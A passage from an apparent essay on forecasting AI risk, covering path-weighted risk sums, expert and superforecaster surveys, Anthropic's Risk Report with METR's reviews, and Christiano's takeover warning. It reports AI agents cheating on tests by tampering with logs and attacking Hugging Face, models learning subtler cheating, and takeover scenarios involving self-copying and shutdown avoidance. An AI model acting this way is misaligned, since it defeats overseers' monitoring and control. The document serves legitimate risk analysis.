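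Questions about causes are even harder to answer. Suppose unemployment has a 30% chance of rising whatever the government does, and the government restricts AI in 60% of the futures where unemployment rises and 10% of those where it doesn't. An accurate conditional forecast would then give a 72% chance of rising unemployment if the government restricts AI and a 16% chance if it doesn't. A minister could easily conclude that restrictions destroy jobs, even though they have no effect on unemployment in this example.

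Long-range forecasts are the hardest to test. Developers can wipe an AI's memory, give it only old data and let it practise forecasting past events, which no human forecaster can do. That helps with questions similar to ones that have already resolved, but superintelligence has no past examples to practise on. Governments and companies are starting to use these systems anyway. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, the start-up Mantic has worked for the British government, and its customers include a large American company that wants to foresee new regulations. A government or company that asks an AI today what its successors will do to the economy in ten years will not be able to score the answer until December 2036.

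## How these forecasts enter estimates of risk

An estimate of the risk from superintelligence depends partly on what weaker AI does first. A forecaster can list the paths the world might take, then estimate the probability of each path and the risk if the world takes it. The forecaster multiplies these two numbers for each path and adds the results to get the total risk. Forecasts of the early effects of AI affect both estimates.

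The table uses the three paths that Forethought sketched, with invented numbers.

| Path | Probability | Weaker AI causes a catastrophe | Superintelligence causes one, if weaker AI has not | Risk on this path | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent intelligence explosion | 40% | 0.5% | 20% | 20.4% | 8.2% |
| Turbocharged economy | 45% | 3% | 12% | 14.6% | 6.6% |
| Epistemics first | 15% | 2% | 6% | 7.9% | 1.2% |

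The total is 16%. If the forecaster moves 20 points of probability from the silent path to the turbocharged economy, it falls to just under 15%. But if the forecaster thinks mass unemployment would leave governments unable to manage superintelligence, and so replaces the 12% with 25%, the total is about 22%, and moving the same 20 points raises it to about 23%. Expecting gradual change therefore lowers the estimate of risk only if the early effects make superintelligence safer.

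### How early effects change the risk

Early failures can lower the risk by warning people while AI is still weak. In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks cheated to get a good score. They tampered with logs and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). On 30 September, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on attacks by AI agents, where METR's president discussed the incident in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety after a wave of such incidents, as *Evidence about risk should be transparent* notes (Cotra, 2026).

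For warnings to make superintelligence safer, people also have to agree on what went wrong and find a remedy that still works on stronger AI. So far they do not agree on the cause. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* observes that each alarming report soon meets a "debunking" that blames poor programming or careless security. According to a list of criticisms in Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic itself wrote to Congress that hacks by Claude were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, and later walked the letter back. Remedies can also remove the warning without removing the danger. When developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly, according to Christiano and Wiblin (2026) in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*.

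A gradual takeoff should also give safety researchers more time, and AI to help them. This lowers the risk only if AI speeds up safety research enough for it to keep up with the research that makes AI more powerful. Suppose safety researchers need ten years at today's pace to make superintelligence safe, and developers need six to build it. If AI triples the speed of both, the safety work takes 3.3 years and superintelligence arrives in two. To finish within those two years, safety researchers would need a fivefold speed-up.

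AI may help safety research less, because it does best on tasks whose results people can easily check, and people can't easily check whether a model would behave well in a situation nobody has tested. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff judged none of the results useful. BetaKit reports in *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”* that Christiano expects people will soon find large parts of AI development extremely hard to follow and will have to rely on AI to check other AI. If the AI doing the checking shares the faults it is supposed to find, more AI labour could make people more confident without making AI safer.

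AI could make institutions better or worse at handling risk. Forethought describes a version of the turbocharged economy in which society is richer, less corrupt, more aware of AI and more willing to pay for safety. That lowers the risk if governments use some of the new wealth and knowledge for safety. In another version, unemployment grows, small elites make the important decisions in secret, and new technologies may set off wars. The risk rises if this leaves governments angry or distracted and they handle superintelligence worse than today's would.

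Weaker AI can also do great harm, which adds directly to the total risk. How much it adds depends on whether defenders get the same abilities in time. Anthropic had models of the Mythos class in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June. In the reply that Zvi reproduces, Amodei says that Anthropic first offered them to a limited group of partners for cyberdefence, and that many companies used those months to secure their systems. They had that time because one company was ahead and chose to wait, and there would be no such gap if several developers reached a dangerous capability in the same month.

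### LEAP's forecasts of harm

The LEAP panel made forecasts about several of these routes between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters said 70% and the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters both gave even odds that such an event, if it happens, would come by 2035, and a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031. For the experts, this implies an overall chance of about 31% by 2035 and 16% by 2031. Experts most often expected the event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

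The panel also considered a far larger catastrophe, in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The table gives the median expert's probabilities for two of the scenarios that Karger and colleagues also used.

| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Moving from slow to rapid progress multiplies the risk by five for 2050 and 2100, and by more than twelve for 2030. Both optimists and pessimists said that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt. Some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective laws before anything could kill a tenth of humanity.

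These figures can replace the invented ones in the same kind of sum. The AI experts in Karger and colleagues' survey gave slow progress a probability of 38%, moderate progress 46% and rapid progress 16%. If the risk with moderate progress is between 2% and 10%, the total risk by 2100 is between 3% and 7%. The range is wide because the moderate scenario has almost half of the probability. Anyone who wants a better estimate should therefore work on the risk in that scenario before refining the chance of rapid progress.

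The panel's median expert also gave about a 25% chance that two of the eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. Experts expected Americans to report $70 billion in cybercrime losses in 2031 with rapid progress, 52% more than the $46 billion expected with slow progress.

Experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The order did not count as such a restriction because Anthropic had already released the models. But it shows that a government can act quickly once it is worried, which supports the view of forecasters who expect warnings to matter.

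### The 2025 pilot

In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts in forecasting AI and ten superforecasters how a forecast of capability should change a forecast of harm. They first asked about a threefold acceleration of AI progress, defined as effective compute growing as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

| Median probability | Experts | Superforecasters |
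|---|---|---|
| Threefold acceleration before 2029 | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI beats human researchers on open-ended projects that take a month | 20.5% | 18% |
| Each of four extreme events in society | over 18% | under 0.5% |

The two groups nearly agreed about acceleration once they assumed that AI could do month-long research, almost entirely because the superforecasters changed their forecasts. The experts' median rose by only half a point, which suggests that they either already expected AI to reach that level or thought other obstacles mattered more. Neither group would have learned much from AI beating people on the day-long problems in RE-Bench, because many of them already expected it.

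The question is still open. METR later found that Anthropic's benchmark scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before. This finding covers one company and uses a different baseline, but it makes a threefold acceleration easier to imagine. The last two-year period that counts begins in January 2027. If the whole industry were now moving at 1.9 times its 2018 to 2024 pace and sped up steadily, it would need to reach about 4.1 times that pace by the end of 2028 to average three times that pace.

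The extreme events included a doubling or halving of the world's energy use within a year and disasters on the scale of COVID-19. On these events, the groups' forecasts stayed far apart even when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. Both groups raised their probabilities by a similar proportion, which does not close the gap between such different numbers. If 18% and 0.5% both double, they become 36% and 1%, and the gap grows from 17.5 points to 35.

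The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, and they expected AGI to change energy use enormously. The superforecasters were split on whether it meant AGI, and they doubted that AGI would change energy use that much, because of physical limits and because people would intervene. The medians are fragile, since there were only 18 participants and some of their forecasts differed by factors of a thousand or more. But Karger and colleagues found a similar pattern in a larger sample, where economists who assumed the same AI capabilities still disagreed about economic growth. Better forecasts of capability would leave much of the disagreement about risk unresolved.

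On LEAP, the superforecasters gave a major harm event a higher probability than the experts did. They accept that AI could cause a disaster that kills dozens of people, but doubt that it will cause one that changes the world.

### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute had already tried to find out what would resolve this disagreement. In April and May 2023 it brought together 11 people who were very concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. They read, argued and made forecasts for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The institute chose people who disagreed strongly, so their forecasts do not represent the views of experts or forecasters in general.

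The concerned group began with a median probability of 25% that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers, and ended at 20%. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap.

Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates gave a reason unrelated to the sceptics: policymakers and the public had started to pay attention to the risk after OpenAI released GPT-4. These participants concluded from this early effect of AI that warnings were working.

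The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. A typical pair of opponents expected the answer to narrow their gap of 22.7 percentage points by only about 1.2 points. The sceptics wanted to see real demonstrations of danger, and several more years without one would have reassured the concerned group.

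AI's near-term economic effects were not a strong test for either side, so forecasts of growth and jobs are unlikely to settle how dangerous superintelligence is. One possible explanation is that the effects of growth on risk offset each other. If fast growth makes governments richer but also more unstable, and gives more warning but less time, then a forecaster who learns that growth will be fast may not know whether to raise or lower their estimate of risk. A measure of how well governments use the warnings they get might be more informative than growth.

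The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group an 88% chance, that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force that determines the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Over the next thousand years, the concerned group gave a 40% chance of a very bad outcome from AI and the sceptics 30%. The disagreement is partly about how quickly AI will diffuse, on a scale of centuries. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the example of large mammals, many of which died out after humans arrived.

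People who give low estimates of the risk do not always want less done about it. One of the sceptics thought a 1% chance that most of humanity would die justified the same policies as a 25% chance.

### Can accuracy decide between them?

The 2022 tournament collected short-range forecasts and estimates of long-range risk from the same people. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the correlations between accuracy on the questions that had resolved and views on risk by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

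Good scores in that tournament are therefore no reason to trust high estimates of risk over low ones, or low ones over high ones. This doesn't show that skill is irrelevant, because the resolved questions also covered subjects far from AI, such as renewable energy and nuclear weapons, and the groups' scores were so close together that a real relationship would have been hard to detect.

The superforecasters were worse than the experts at forecasting AI benchmarks and the Mathematical Olympiad. They should probably raise their estimates of the danger somewhat, since nearly everyone agrees that faster progress is riskier. But a sceptic who started at 0.12% and applied the fivefold increase that LEAP's experts see between slow and rapid progress would reach only 0.6%. Most of the gap in risk estimates comes from beliefs about what powerful AI would do, and benchmark results provide little evidence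 about that.

### When a model is too weak to be dangerous

AI companies already use judgements about capability to assess risk. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. The first claim in the argument is that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harmful things without anyone noticing. Later claims are that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely and that safeguards would probably limit the harm. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the document, the company rated the risk as low, up from "very low" in its previous report.

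METR's reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less weight to alignment training and safeguards. They considered Anthropic's evidence far from adequate for ruling out misalignment, and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

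A company that judges a model safe because it is too weak to cause a catastrophe has to repeat that judgement for every new model. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a model could cause a catastrophe if it acted against its developers, a 20% chance that such a model would try, and a 50% chance that the safeguards would fail. The risk is 0.02 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.2%. If its successor has a 50% chance of being capable enough, the risk rises to 5%, even though alignment and safeguards have not changed. The company can use forecasts of capability to estimate how long it has to improve alignment and safeguards, which is not long if time horizons double every four months.

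Sudden progress would be worse, because the company might not discover the change until after it had started using the model. Anthropic acknowledges, as a limitation of its argument, that the relevant abilities could change suddenly with scale. The tests are also becoming too easy. In the same report, Anthropic kept its rating for the risk from automated research at low, but the blogger thinks it was less confident in that rating because the models now score close to the maximum on its best tests. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

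Cotra thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even for the next few months. Nobody has a settled way to measure whether an AI would try to undermine human control, and good scores on alignment tests may only show that training taught the model to pass them.

### Christiano's warning

Christiano, who did the most to make the case for gradual takeoff, now gives some of the most alarming forecasts. On 9 November 2026, in the first of three lectures in Toronto, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By takeover he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and that a president could no more stop them than one person could stop the American army. He had joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September but was speaking for himself.

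He gave no precise probability because he knows of no model or set of past cases from which to derive one. He thinks the odds would be something like a coin flip if developers built AI in the fastest and easiest way. He expects them to be more careful and hopes the real probability is much lower, but still considers the risk exceptionally high. In September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, according to Infobae. Over the following two months he raised his probability of continued acceleration in AI progress from 50% to about two-thirds. If all of the 15% depended on such an acceleration and nothing else changed, the three-year estimate would now be 20%.

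This is compatible with the view that cruder systems come first. Christiano thinks early versions of the danger have already appeared. In his account, the Hugging Face attack followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents did not treat people as obstacles and were not trying to take over completely. The harm was very small, but he thinks much stronger systems with the same faults could do irreversible harm. Gradual change reduces the risk only if people use the chance it gives them to learn from such failures.

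Gradual change can also make a takeover easier, because an AI would have more robots and automated infrastructure to seize than in a world like today's. BetaKit reports in *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) that Christiano also sees risks for people who refuse to use AI while their rivals do. That pressure could lead companies and armies to depend on systems they do not trust.

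However, he may have moved towards the abrupt view, so his warning is not a clear example of the gradual one. In his second lecture he described October's advances in mathematics as greater than those of the previous decade, and asked what would happen if machine learning research progressed similarly. He had said years earlier that gold at the Mathematical Olympiad might raise his probability of a hard takeoff to 50%.

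Christiano is also well outside the consensus. LEAP's median expert gave only a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2030, even with rapid progress. A takeover need not kill that many people, but he thinks many would probably die, so the difference in definitions does not explain all of the fifteenfold gap between the estimates. Mother Jones calls the idea that AI could overthrow a government within six months an outlier. It also notes that the circle of people giving these warnings is small, and that Christiano and Cotra are married. Their agreement should therefore count for less than agreement between two strangers.

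The Breakthrough Journal article, written by two longtime critics of predictions of environmental catastrophe, objects to giving such probabilities at all. It argues that new risks usually turn out to resemble old ones, and that the useful remedies are less sweeping than either side supposes. The article is right that the numbers look more exact than they are, and Christiano says much the same about his own. But low estimates are uncertain too, and the uncertainty does not settle how much a government should spend on prevention.

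### What to prepare for first

Forethought argues that many people should work on the early changes. People alive after the first big change can work on the later ones. More of them will probably be paying attention to AI, and they may have AI to do the work. A researcher who spends 2027 on a problem that AI could solve in a week in 2030 will have added little, unless the answer is needed before then. Early changes also affect how competent the world is when the harder problems arrive. Forethought suspects that the silent path gets too much attention partly because it is easier to picture than a world that AI has already transformed. It accepts that some later problems need an early start, and that small changes will tend to come before the ones that matter most.

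One argument for concentrating on superintelligence is that the interval before it might be short. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) expect AI with human-level generality to lead quickly to AI that far exceeds people. They expect human extinction if anyone builds such AI with anything like current methods. They point out that in Go, AI went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. If AI in general advances that quickly, society will have no time to use what it learned from the early changes, and nobody will be left to correct a mistake. On this view, the urgent task is to get governments to act aggressively now.

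Go is a favourable example because a program can play millions of games against itself and get each result immediately. AI drivers have been close to human ability for years without improving as suddenly. But the argument requires only that AI research behave like Go.

Good behaviour by today's models is only weak evidence against this worry. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay adapted from a document for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub (2025) considers most current language models pretty well aligned but is still very worried about later ones.

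The choice between working on superintelligence and working on early changes depends on the probability of the silent path and on how much each kind of work achieves. Suppose a year of work on superintelligence reduces the risk by 1 point on the silent path and by 0.4 points on the other paths, where AI will later do much of the same work. Suppose also that a year of work on early changes reduces the risk by 0.9 points on the other paths but has no effect on the silent path. The two are then equally useful if the silent path has a probability of one in three, and work on superintelligence should come first if the probability is higher.

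Forethought published its essay in December 2025, before METR found that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic while ordinary firms had changed little. METR's finding makes the silent path more likely than it looked then and strengthens the case for working on superintelligence directly. That case is still uncertain because nobody has measured how much either kind of work reduces the risk.

Some work, such as outside evaluation, is useful however AI develops. Evaluators with good access to AI companies can warn of both dangerous abilities in weaker models and an approaching intelligence explosion. They currently need the companies' permission for that access. Anthropic has said it is giving six METR staff access like that of its own employees, but rules for such audits are developing slowly through state laws, Congress and agreements with the White House.
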